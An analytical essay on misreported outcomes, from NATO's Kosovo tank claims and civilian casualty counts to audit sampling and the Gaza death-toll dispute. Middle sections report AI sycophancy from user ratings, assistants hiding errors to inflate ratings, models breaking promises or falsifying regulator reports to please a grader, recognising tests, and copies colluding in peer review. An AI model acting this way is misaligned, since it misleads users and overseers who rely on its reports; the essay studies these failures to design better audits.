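NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make Serb forces leave Kosovo, where they were driving out ethnic Albanians. On June 10, as the bombing ended, the US defense secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented a chart that listed Yugoslav losses in Kosovo as about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces and mortars. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, points out that the chart did not specify whether NATO had destroyed these, damaged them or only attacked them, though officials at the briefing spoke of destruction and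 "kills". The tank figure also included self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air.

Six days later, the Yugoslav general Nebojsa Pavkovic announced that his army had lost 13 tanks. NATO meanwhile lowered its own figure to 110. Pavkovic also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes, when Yugoslav fire had brought down two.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, then ordered a review. About 200 people spent nine weeks checking 1,955 pilots' reports, and a team of 35 visited 429 locations in Kosovo. The reviewers counted a strike as successful only if at least one source besides the aircrew's report supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite image or a forward air controller. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results for the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns:

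| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on the ground | 26 |
| No wreck, but support from several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of another strike | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Total | 181 |

NATO added the 26 to the 67 and announced 93 successful strikes. A British defence minister explained to Parliament that a successful strike in this total meant a vehicle "destroyed or damaged" (Hansard, 2000).

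All 88 rejected reports could have come from honest pilots. Two pilots can attack the same tank and each report it truthfully, and the Yugoslav army built the decoys to fool observers. The 60 unconfirmed reports may include many real hits. NATO struck 26 vehicles in this category if only wrecks count, and 153 if every unconfirmed report was a hit on a different vehicle. The original claim of 120 falls inside that range, so the review did not prove it false, but it did show that much of the claim had no support beyond the aircrews' word.

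A second source is also worth less if it is likely to miss the same things as the first. A cockpit video, for example, is filmed from the same aircraft as the pilot's report, at the same height and through the same smoke. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), 55% of the confirmed strikes of all kinds had only one supporting source.

### The missing wrecks

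NATO argued that there were few wrecks because the Yugoslavs had taken damaged vehicles away, as armies normally do. The ground team arrived in July, when even the most recent strike sites were about four weeks old. By then, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *True Blue* (2000), the Yugoslavs had used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove tanks during their withdrawal. NATO also cited tracks left where tanks had been dragged off.

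Nardulli and colleagues doubt this explanation. They write that the ground team found no drag marks, that the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters, and that it would have been strange to risk moving useless wrecks under constant air attack. A pilot told reporters that bombers had destroyed "quite a few vehicles" near Mount Pastrik, but the team found neither wrecks nor fragments there.

Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations do not settle the matter. They list 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a drop of nine, and only one fewer self-propelled howitzer. But the ground team had found the wrecks of 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Yugoslavia may have replaced some vehicles, some of the wrecks may have been of types the agreement did not cover, or the declarations may have been wrong. Whatever the reason, the declarations omit losses that both sides of the argument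 accept, and they would not show damage to a tank that the army had repaired.

In May 2000, *Newsweek* reported that a suppressed Air Force study had found only 14 destroyed tanks, 18 armoured personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. The Air & Space Forces Association replied that the magazine had obtained a working draft by the ground team, whose job was to examine the equipment that remained. The 14 tanks and the 12 self-propelled guns made up the 26 wrecks that Clark had announced the previous September. The reply is convincing on this point and removes much of the apparent scandal, but it is weaker evidence that the other 67 vehicles were hit.

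The ground survey's outcome data were missing not at random. If NATO was right about the removals, burned-out tanks stayed where they were while tanks with broken tracks left the province, so whether anyone found a tank depended on how badly it was damaged. A survey of wrecks can give a minimum for the number destroyed but is little help in estimating the number damaged.

Almost everyone who counted tanks had a stake in the result. The Air & Space Forces Association speaks for supporters of the Air Force, and Rebecca Grant, who wrote *True Blue*, had been an Air Force consultant on the analysis of the war. She acknowledges that tank counts matter because the services disagree about whether aircraft or soldiers are better at stopping an army. The Army paid for the study by Nardulli and colleagues. The count of 26 wrecks is the most reliable figure because parties with opposite interests accept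 it. Beyond those 26, the evidence is more consistent with a fair number of damaged vehicles than with dozens more destroyed ones.

In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019), a pilot, describes returning to Kosovo in 2010 to check his own reports at six places he had attacked. Where he had seen his target clearly, witnesses confirmed his reports. They remembered the self-propelled gun he hit on April 8, 1999, and said the Serbs or the peacekeepers had towed other damaged vehicles away. Witnesses did not confirm the one strike in which he had inferred his target from indirect signs. He had attacked a barn near the village of Viti after noticing heavy tracks in the mud and empty earthworks of the kind tanks used.

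Haun calls this evidence anecdotal and biased. He chose sites near main roads for safety, and two of his main witnesses had fought for the Albanian guerrillas whom the bombing helped. Still, a database could easily include a column for whether the source of each report saw what happened or inferred it, which would let an analyst estimate the error rate of each kind of report separately.

### Success and harm lean opposite ways

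On the day of the 120-tank briefing, Cohen also told reporters that the Pentagon had confirmed "just 20 incidents" in which stray weapons caused collateral damage (quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Verbatim Special*). Human Rights Watch later documented 90 incidents in which NATO bombing killed civilians.

| | American claim, June 1999 | Yugoslav claims | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
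| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 120 | 13 | 93 struck, including 26 found destroyed |
| Civilian harm | 20 incidents | 1,200 to 5,000 deaths | 90 incidents, about 500 deaths |

Each side's claims erred in its own favour on both counts. Part of the American gap comes from definitions, because Cohen's phrase leaves out civilians who died when a weapon hit its intended target. The deputy defense secretary later put a third of the 30 incidents that the Pentagon acknowledged in that category. But those 30 are only a third of the incidents that Human Rights Watch found.

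An outside recorder can also be biased. Human Rights Watch campaigns for governments to answer for civilian deaths, which could make it too ready to believe reports of them, but its handling of doubtful cases suggests it wasn't. It dropped eight incidents because it couldn't verify them or because the dead turned out to be soldiers or paramilitaries. Yugoslavia blamed NATO for the deaths of 95 prisoners at Dubrava prison, but Human Rights Watch concluded that bombs had killed about 19 of them and that guards and security forces had executed at least 76.

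The Yugoslav government also claimed fewer deaths when it had to give details. Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) notes that the foreign ministry spoke of "several thousands" killed, while its own detailed book listed around 400, fewer than Human Rights Watch found. The book was incomplete, but inventing a named victim at a named place is harder than inflating a total, so an analyst has good reason to trust itemized claims more.

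These opposite errors compound when a planner weighs benefit against harm. Suppose an operator reports 1.3 times as many successes as it had and a quarter of the harm it caused. The true harm per success is then 5.2 times the reported figure. The operator could make both mistakes in good faith, for instance if pilots report the targets they hit and nobody checks for other damage. American units that investigated claims about their own strikes in Iraq and Syria were in a similar position.

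Strict rules of evidence can make this worse. NATO's reviewers rejected nearly half of the pilots' reports for lack of a second source. Although that rule is cautious for counting tanks, it would be reckless for civilian deaths because it would count every death with a single witness as zero. Developers should store the claim, its source and the supporting evidence in separate columns, and decide afterwards how much proof each use requires.

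### When users reward agreement

User ratings are the most common reports of outcomes in commercial AI, and they can be biased even when nobody means to mislead. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

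OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A user who clicks thumbs-up honestly reports that the answer was pleasant to read. If the answer encouraged a rash decision, the harm comes days or weeks later, when nobody asks for a rating. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The shoppers in Kongsilp's experiment had the same effect on training when they thanked an agent that had failed them.

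OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch this. It tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage, so the test shared a bias with the training. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no formal evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well. It has since called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good. OpenAI is describing its own work, but its account is more credible because it admits a mistake.

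### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

Users saw the answers they were rating, but an AI agent that runs commands or manages files does much of its work out of sight, so its raters have to guess at that part. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when developers train a model on such ratings.

In their theory, an evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the expected value under that belief. For any policy,

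average rated value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose policy A is truly the best, but policy B gets the best ratings. Compared with A, B must lead the evaluator to overestimate its value more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first effect deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one must occur whenever training on the ratings leads to a policy like B, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

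One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress the error messages. Suppose the installation works 60% of the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −10, a failure with a hidden error −15, and not trying 0. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, and so rates the outcome at 0.2 × (−15) = −3.

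| Policy | True average | Rated average |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 4.8 |
| Do not try | 0 | −3 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding the errors as long as an evaluator who sees a silent log puts the chance of a hidden failure below two-thirds. The silent log is ambiguous in the same way as a zero in a harm database.

More suspicious evaluators create a different problem. In another example, the evaluator assumes that the assistant skipped any step it didn't report, so the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. A harm model's operator might likewise spend effort documenting safe actions without reducing the number of unsafe ones.

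Developers could try to model what the evaluator sees and believes. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, this led to the best policy three times, compared with none for standard training, although they attribute one of the three to luck. But a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so even with a perfect model of the evaluator, developers can't tell from the ratings how much the evaluator would mind that. The theory also assumes that evaluators rate consistently according to their beliefs, and the method would do worse with real evaluators.

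### Training that favours the grader

Much AI training now uses automatic graders. A model can score well by doing what its developers intend or by doing whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical until they conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out which of the two a model follows.

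Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. The copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

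| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: the grader rewards finishing | 40% | 87% |
| Documents: the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

A second test is more relevant to harm records, because the model had to choose whether to falsify reports to a regulator. Again, the documents about the grader made little difference early in training and a large difference late. In 14 further tests about harmless coding style choices, the grader's influence grew over the training run, while the relative influence of users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less.

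Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified that party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The evidence is strong that this run increased deference to the grader, but only suggestive for other runs.

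The 9% matters as much as the 87% for a harm model. The late version was fairly honest when its training documents described a grader that rewards honesty. An auditor who tested it only with such documents would conclude that its reports were reliable. An AI system may therefore overstate or understate the harm it caused, depending on what its training taught it about grading. Some AI systems have also interfered with evaluations directly, so developers should keep outcome records and grading software where the system can't change them.

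### Putting a limit on false records

An analyst who can't identify the false records may still be able to put an upper limit on their number. If at most a share e of yes-or-no records is false, the true rate is within e of the recorded rate, because each false record changes the count by one. For example, if 40 of 1,000 records report harm and up to 10% of the records are false, the true rate is between 0% and 14%, since as many as 100 harms could have gone unreported, or all 40 reported harms could be invented.

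Knowing whether reporters tend to hide harm or invent it narrows the range of possible harm rates. The true rate is between 4% and 14% if they sometimes hide harm but never invent it, and between 0% and 4% if they sometimes invent harm but never hide it.

In the earlier example of a thousand actions, 85 harmful actions had a zero in the database, so 8.5% of the records were false. A 10% cap on false records would have been correct, and the true rate of 12.5% falls inside the resulting range. The cap helps much less with comparisons. All 100 possible false entries might concern the 500 actions against buildings, so the range for buildings is 0% to 24%. The range for actions in the open is the same, so the analyst can't tell which setting is more dangerous, although one is four times as dangerous as the other.

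Errors in death counts are harder to bound than errors in yes-or-no records, since a single false zero could have hidden the 105 deaths at al-Jadidah. If a fraction e of the records is false and no action can kill more than M people, the average number of deaths per action may be wrong by up to e × M. If M is 100 and 1% of the records are false, the average could be too low by one death per action.

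The value of e has to come from outside the records, ideally from a random sample that someone independent has investigated thoroughly, because an operator's estimate of its own error rate is also a report from an interested party. The cap can also go out of date. Once reporters learn that their reports determine which actions the system may take, they have more reason to misreport, and they will do so where a false entry changes the decision.

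### Making false reports costly

Audits can discourage false reports as well as measure them. A risk-neutral reporter, meaning one who cares only about the average result, will report truthfully if

audit probability × penalty > gain from the false report.

If hiding an incident is worth 10 to a unit and the penalty is 100, the chance of an audit must be above 10% to deter the unit from hiding it, assuming that an audit always exposes the falsehood. If audits expose only a share d of falsehoods, the expected penalty is audit probability × d × penalty, so raising d tenfold deters as much as auditing ten times as many reports. Aerial video seems to have detected about one in ten of the Afghan casualty incidents that ground investigators later confirmed. With d at 10%, auditing every report by video would only raise the expected penalty to 10, which equals the gain.

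Rare audits deter false reports only if the penalties are very large. If a unit had faced a random one-in-1,311 chance of a site visit, the rate in the files from Iraq and Syria, the penalty would have had to exceed 1,311 times the gain from a false report, but there is a limit to how much a penalty can damage a commander's career.

Penalties can also suppress honest reports. A pilot or nurse who faces punishment for every claim that later proves wrong will stop reporting uncertain cases, which are often the ones an investigator most needs. The penalty should therefore depend on evidence that the reporter knew the claim was false, and someone who promptly reports their own mistake should face a much smaller penalty than someone who conceals one.

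For an AI system, the penalty is a lower reward in training. It works only if the system can't tell audited cases from unaudited ones, because otherwise the probability of an audit is effectively zero in every case the system doesn't recognize as one. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognized a conflict between grader and user as a test and changed their answer.

### Anticipating manipulation

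In another approach, called strategic classification, the designer assumes that people will see the decision rule and change the data they report if they would gain more than they lose by doing so. The designer then picks and announces the rule that works best after everyone has responded.

Suppose a commander wants to approve only strikes with an honest estimate of at most five civilian deaths. Planners can rework an estimate, as they did before the strike on Hawija, but lowering it by more than three deaths takes more effort than approval is worth. The commander can then set the official limit at two. Planners can get any strike with an honest estimate of up to five approved, but none above that. However, scrupulous planners who submit honest estimates of three, four or five will now be refused.

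This calculation requires knowing how much effort manipulation takes and how much the reporter gains from it. It also assumes that each reporter acts alone. If a whole unit wants approval, one officer can write a template that lowers everybody's estimates with almost no effort per estimate, and no limit is then low enough to deter manipulation. The calculation fails for an enemy too, because an enemy gains from the model's errors rather than from approval, as Yugoslavia did when its decoys attracted bombs, and the operator rarely knows what resources such deceptions require.

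### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

Peer prediction tries to reward honesty without anyone knowing the truth. It rests on the idea that honest observers of the same event will give related answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. An "expert", which can be a small and weak model, predicts one participant's answer twice, once without any help and once after seeing another participant's answer. The helper's score is

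log P(other answer | helper's answer) − log P(other answer).

Suppose that half of all strikes cause harm and two observers each judge correctly 90% of the time. If both are honest, they agree on 82% of strikes, and each earns 0.22 points on average. If one observer switches to reporting "no harm" every time, that observer's average falls to −0.26. An observer therefore scores higher by reporting honestly, as long as the other observer is honest.

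Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this for participants who share the same background beliefs. If their beliefs differ, it still holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough. In one experiment, rewards from an expert model restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, though the expert was about a sixtieth of its size. When one model instead judged another directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold difference in size.

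The proof shows that when participants share beliefs, nobody gains by abandoning honesty alone, and no other stable pattern of answers gives anyone a higher reward. But it assumes that each participant's answer depends only on what that participant privately believes, so it doesn't cover participants who coordinate on an outside signal. Suppose both observers stop looking at the strikes and copy a shared summary that reads "harm" half of the time, whatever happened. They always agree, and once the expert has learned to expect this, each scores 0.69 points, about three times the reward for looking at the strikes and reporting honestly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this weakness is unavoidable whenever participants can coordinate on a signal that is easy to observe, such as a label or a picture, instead of making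 the effort to evaluate.

Members of a military unit share many signals they could use to coordinate their reports, including the estimate made before a strike and the answer their commander would like. Copies of one AI model may coordinate without communicating, because their shared training gave them the same habits. If several copies review each other's harm reports, their agreement is weak evidence that the reports are true.

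Gao and colleagues compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme based on random audits. With some probability, a trusted evaluator checks the item, and the participant's reward depends on agreeing with that evaluator. Otherwise the participant gets the reward unconditionally. This scheme gives stronger guarantees than many peer-prediction schemes and uses fewer checks. Collusion doesn't help the participants, because the evaluator isn't part of it.

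An analyst can't apply these payments and penalties to an enemy. Pavkovic faced no scoring penalty for announcing the loss of 13 tanks, and he was speaking to an audience at home. The analyst has to rely on evidence that the enemy can't arrange or remove in time. In Kosovo, the best chance of getting such evidence was overhead imagery taken within hours of a strike, before anyone could tow the vehicles away.

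## Collecting outcomes the system does not control

Methods that use hospital surges, lenient judges or rewards for honesty all rely on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the record. New data can replace some of those assumptions, provided that the outcomes people learn about are selected at random. Developers can randomize the system's actions, so that it sometimes does what it would normally avoid. Or they can pick actions at random and have investigators establish what those actions did, regardless of what anyone expects them to find.

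Choosing some actions at random provides data on options the system has abandoned. Finding harm that the system caused but nobody recorded requires random checks. In the example of the thousand actions, if a coin toss decided between open sites and buildings, the recorded harm rate would still be 4% for both, and only checks would reveal the 20% rate in buildings.

### Tasting apples

Someone learning to choose apples by eye finds out how an apple tastes only by biting into it. In a 2000 paper, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named learning from this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting". In the version that *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines, the learner sees a case, predicts 0 or 1, and finds out the right answer only if it predicts 1. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives spam filtering as a common example.

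The learner has to taste some apples that look bad. Suppose that with full feedback it would wrongly reject at most 4 good apples before it found the right rule. With one-sided feedback, it tastes a random 2% of the apples it would otherwise reject, so it discovers about one in 50 of its wrong rejections. Over 10,000 apples, it loses up to about 200 good apples this way (4 × 50) and makes up to 200 test bites, mostly of bad apples. Tasting more would lose fewer good apples but take more test bites, and a 2% rate minimizes the total of the two. With four times as many apples, the best rate falls to 1% and the total only doubles.

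*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can do without a lottery for any class of rules that is learnable in the easiest standard setting. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses the order in which it takes the cases. A lottery is still useful for a harm model, because it also produces the propensities that off-policy evaluation needs.

### How long to keep trying

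*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Dennis Wei, 2021) works out how a lender should act when it sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. If applicants are indistinguishable, the best policy is to accept them while the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, and the threshold becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

Early loans are worth more because they also provide information. Suppose a bank breaks even at 80% repayment, and a new group of applicants is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 95% or 55%. The expected rate is 75%, so each loan loses 0.05 units on average. After twenty loans, the bank would have lost 1 unit on average and would almost certainly know which rate is correct. If it is 95%, the next 1,000 loans earn 150 units on average, so the trial is worth about 75 units on average. But if the bank had already made 1,000 loans and 75% had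 been repaid, it would learn almost nothing from another loan and should stop lending to the group.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows that if the bank values future profits less than present ones, its best policy is to stop accepting once the estimate falls below the threshold. Stopping is permanent because the bank then sees no new outcomes that could change the estimate, so even the optimal policy can produce the hot stove effect. If the bank cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of accepting.

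### Why trying harmful actions is different

These calculations add up gains and losses as if they fell on one person. A bank that lends to doubtful applicants mostly risks its own money, but when a harm model explores, the people who get hurt are rarely the people who benefit from better predictions later. They usually haven't agreed to take part, and nobody can undo a death. In war, an attack needs a military purpose, so it can't be justified as a way to improve a dataset.

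Investigators could estimate the harm rate in buildings from 50 new strikes carried out for that purpose or from 50 past strikes. Both would give a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but the new strikes would harm civilians about ten times, whereas investigating past strikes would find about ten harmful ones that had already happened. Somebody would also have to investigate the new strikes to learn anything from them, so it makes more sense to investigate the old ones.

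Exploration is still appropriate when reviewers would approve every option even if nobody learned anything from it. If a planner can't tell whether waiting one hour or two is safer, choosing between them at random puts nobody at an obvious disadvantage. Even then, developers should log the probability of each option, check every outcome, and set a limit in advance on how much harm they will accept before stopping. The limit should use a pessimistic estimate of the harm rate, because the model's own estimate is in doubt.

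Checks cover only actions that somebody took, so no amount of spending on them can show what a rejected option would have done.

### Drawing an audit

An audit is a thorough check of the true outcome in cases picked by a known random rule. Each step of an audit can go wrong.

1. Make a list of all the actions, called the sampling frame. It must not depend on whether anyone alleged harm. For air strikes, an auditor could compare the strike log with records of weapons used, which would expose missing strikes.
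2. Divide the list into strata, or groups of similar actions, such as those in the open and those against buildings.
3. Give every action in a stratum a known chance of selection above zero, and draw the sample after the actions are over, so that units can't take extra care at the chosen sites.
4. Send investigators who don't answer to the unit that acted, and don't tell them what the model predicted or what the database already contains.
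5. Pursue the cases where witnesses refuse to talk or the first visit fails.
6. Weight each result by one divided by its chance of selection.

In the running example, suppose auditors investigate 100 of the 1,000 actions, 50 from each setting. On average, they find 2.5 harmful actions in the open and 10 in buildings.

| | In the open | Against buildings | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 50 | 50 | 100 |
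| Harmful actions found | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Estimated harm rate | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Standard error | 3 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| Recorded harm rate | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The audits also give an estimate of the share of harms that were recorded. A harm rate of 12.5% implies 125 harmful actions, and the database has 40, or about 32% of them. This share is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from about 6% to 19%, so the database could hold anywhere from 21% to 65% of the harms. But even the low end of the interval for the harm rate is above the recorded 4%, so a hundred audits are enough to show that the database undercounts harm.

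The weights matter most when the chances of selection are unequal. If auditors investigate 20 open sites and 80 buildings, they find harm in 17% of cases on average, and weighting brings the estimate back to 12.5%.

Changing the weights is not enough to correct for missed visits. Suppose auditors reach 40 of the 50 buildings and find harm in 6. If nobody learns anything about the other ten, the share of harmful actions in the sample could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Replacing the ten with buildings that are easier to reach would hide the missing outcomes but leave them unknown. A better solution, which Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed for surveys in 1946, is to choose some of the missing cases at random and spend whatever it takes to reach them. If auditors follow up on five of the ten this way and find harm in two, each of the five counts double, so the estimated total is 6 +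 4 = 10 harmful actions in 50, or 20%.

Random audits also keep a low forecast from seeming correct only because nobody checked the outcome, since the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the forecast. Developers should keep running them after each update, because a share measured under one policy may not hold under the next.

Random audits can still miss rare harms. If 100 audits find no harm, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which might be intolerable for an action the system takes every day.

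### Adding cheap labels

A full investigation takes a lot of resources, but a quick check of every action may be feasible. Statisticians combine the two through two-phase sampling, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1938. They first collect an easily measured indicator for a large number of cases, then collect the true outcome for a random subsample whose selection can depend on the indicator.

Suppose a model examines satellite images of 500 buildings, of which 100 are harmful and 400 are harmless. It flags 60% of the harmful buildings and 5% of the harmless ones, so there are 80 flagged buildings, 60 of them harmful, and 420 unflagged ones, 40 of them harmful. The auditors can carry out 50 investigations and want to estimate the overall harm rate. Their estimate will be more precise if they send most of the investigations to the unflagged buildings, which make up 84% of the total, and weight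 each group's harm rate by its size.

| Flagged buildings audited | Unflagged buildings audited | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 7.9 points |
| 11 | 39 | 4.5 points |
| Random, ignoring the flags | | 5.7 points |

Concentrating audits on the flagged buildings gives a worse estimate than ignoring the flags. The auditors already know that most flagged buildings are harmful, and the main uncertainty is how much harm the model missed among the other 420. An organization that wants to find and compensate victims has good reason to start with the flagged buildings, but it should treat that as a separate task with its own budget.

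Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same idea for labels produced by a machine-learning model. If f(x) is the model's label for a case, N the number of cases and n the number of random audits, then

estimated harm rate = (1/N) Σ f(xₖ) + (1/n) Σ [Yⱼ − f(xⱼ)].

The first sum runs over all the cases and the second over the audited ones. This is the doubly robust formula again, with the chance of an audit in place of the propensity. The auditors set that chance themselves, so one of the formula's two components is certain to be right.

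With 50 random audits of the 500 buildings, every row below gives 20% on average:

| Labels for all 500 buildings | Rate from labels alone | Average correction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.7 points |
| The existing record | 4% | +16 points | 5.2 points |
| Model that flags 60% of harm and 5% of harmless cases | 16% | +4 points | 4.9 points |
| Model that flags 90% of harm and 2% of harmless cases | 19.6% | +0.4 points | 2.7 points |

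Matching the best model's precision with audits alone would take more than 200 audits. The mediocre model reduces the number of audits needed only slightly. Labels that are wrong often enough can make the estimate less precise than one from audits alone, though a later version of the method avoids this by giving poor labels less weight. As in off-policy evaluation, developers must keep the audited cases out of the model's training data, or the correction will be too small.

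### Two lists of the same harm

When nobody can draw a random sample but two groups have compiled separate lists of harms, capture–recapture estimates the total from how much the lists overlap. Biologists developed the method to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals appear in the next.

Suppose an official list contains 40 harmful actions, an independent list contains 50, and 16 appear on both. The official list then includes 16/50 = 32% of the cases on the other list. If it includes the same share of all the harm, the total is 40 / 0.32 = 125. In general,

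total = (first list × second list) / overlap.

The official list can cover some settings much better than others without causing an error in the estimate. In the running example, it includes 20 of the 25 harmful actions in the open and 20 of the 100 in buildings. If the independent group finds 40% of the harmful actions in each setting, it lists 10 in the open and 40 in buildings. Eight from each setting are also on the official list, and the formula returns the correct total of 125.

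The estimate is too low when both groups tend to find the same visible cases. If the lists share 30 cases instead of 16, the estimate falls from 125 to 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67. The two lists already contain 60 different cases, so the method would add only 7 and miss the other 58. An analyst might take the large overlap as a sign that both lists are nearly complete.

Separate calculations can help if a recorded detail, such as the setting, explains the overlap. Suppose the independent group finds 20 of the harmful actions in the open and 30 of those in buildings, and that 16 of the 20 and 6 of the 30 are also on the official list. Pooling the two settings gives an estimated total of 91. Calculating each setting separately gives 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 and 20 × 30 / 6 = 100, which again add up to 125. No calculation helps if the detail that explains the overlap was not recorded, such as whether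 a victim had relatives who could speak to strangers.

Failed matches make the estimate too high. If clerks miss 4 of the 16 shared cases because of different spellings, the estimate rises to 167. It also rises if people who report to one list are less likely to report to the other. A third list lets analysts estimate some of this dependence between lists, but they still need an assumption about the cases missing from all three.

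### Counting deaths in Gaza

The war in Gaza has provided a recent, closely debated test of these methods. The Gaza Ministry of Health, part of the Hamas-run administration, publishes a list of people killed. In January 2025, *The Lancet* published a capture–recapture study by Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues that compared hospital morgue records, an online survey and obituaries on social media. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Gaza*, the study estimated that 64,260 people died from injuries between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024. The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths by then, 41% below the study's estimate.

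Brown (2025) criticizes the matching of names across lists in a hostile opinion column, *Searching for High-Quality, Unbiased, Honest Statistical Research*. He argues that name variants and mistaken ages would hide true matches and inflate the total. The survey had 7,581 names and the obituaries 3,190, with 548 on both, which gives an estimated total of 44,130. The other two pairs give 52,034 and 79,686. His objection is reasonable, because missing 90 matches between the survey and the obituaries would have been enough to raise that pair's estimate from the ministry's figure to 44,130.

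Brown's other complaint is weaker. All three of these results fall outside the study's 95% interval (55,298 to 78,525), and he takes this as proof that the inputs are worthless. But each two-list estimate assumes that its lists are independent, and the spread suggests that they aren't. For instance, families might use an online form mainly for deaths that no hospital recorded, which would make the overlap too small. Analysts use three lists so that they can model such links, but the results depend heavily on the choice of model. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, note that plausible models gave intervals ranging from 47,457 to 88,332, and that two of the three lists came from the ministry.

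Spagat and colleagues used a household survey instead of lists. Between December 30, 2024 and January 5, 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households at 200 sampling points. They asked one person in each household to name everyone who had lived there on October 6, 2023, and only then asked what had happened to each of them. The answers covered 9,729 people, 393 of whom had died violently. The weighted estimate is 75,200 violent deaths by January 5, with a 95% interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's figure for the period was 49,090, which is 35% lower.

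The survey resembles an audit that samples people instead of actions, and it had the usual gaps. Only 58 of 2,058 households refused, but a household with no survivors could not appear in the sample. About a fifth of the population remained in areas that the interviewers could not enter, so displaced people from those areas represented those who stayed. Spagat and colleagues calculate that higher mortality in those areas could raise the estimate by 7% to 27%. They also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive.

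### The dispute over the survey

In 2026, the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin published a critical letter in the same journal. Their objections, listed in the AlphaGalileo press release *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, include overlapping sampling areas and interviewers who covered only small parts of their assigned areas. Most seriously, Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that one team carried out about 8% of the interviews but recorded roughly a quarter of the violent deaths. The households it interviewed were also unusually small and had few children. In one place it reported deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none.

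Spagat and colleagues had reported this team's high death count themselves. They found that three of its sampling points were in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families and five were in heavily attacked areas. Without the team, the estimate falls to 64,100, still well above the ministry's figure. Zlochin would also drop a second team, and says that this lowers the total by more than a fifth, bringing it within the margin of error of the ministry's count. Bereaved families in shelters are part of the population, so deleting them could bias the estimate downwards. But the odd household sizes suggest that this team selected households differently, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

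Another worry, raised by DellaPergola, is that when a family split up during the war, both halves might report the same death. Spagat (2025) replied that the chance of selecting both halves, out of roughly 400,000 households, is tiny. This answers only part of the worry, because a family that split in two is about twice as likely to be selected, even if interviewers never meet both halves. That biases the estimate if split families had a different death rate from others. For example, if half the population came from split families that lost 6% of their members, and the rest lost 3%, the true death rate would be 4.5% but the survey would find 5%.

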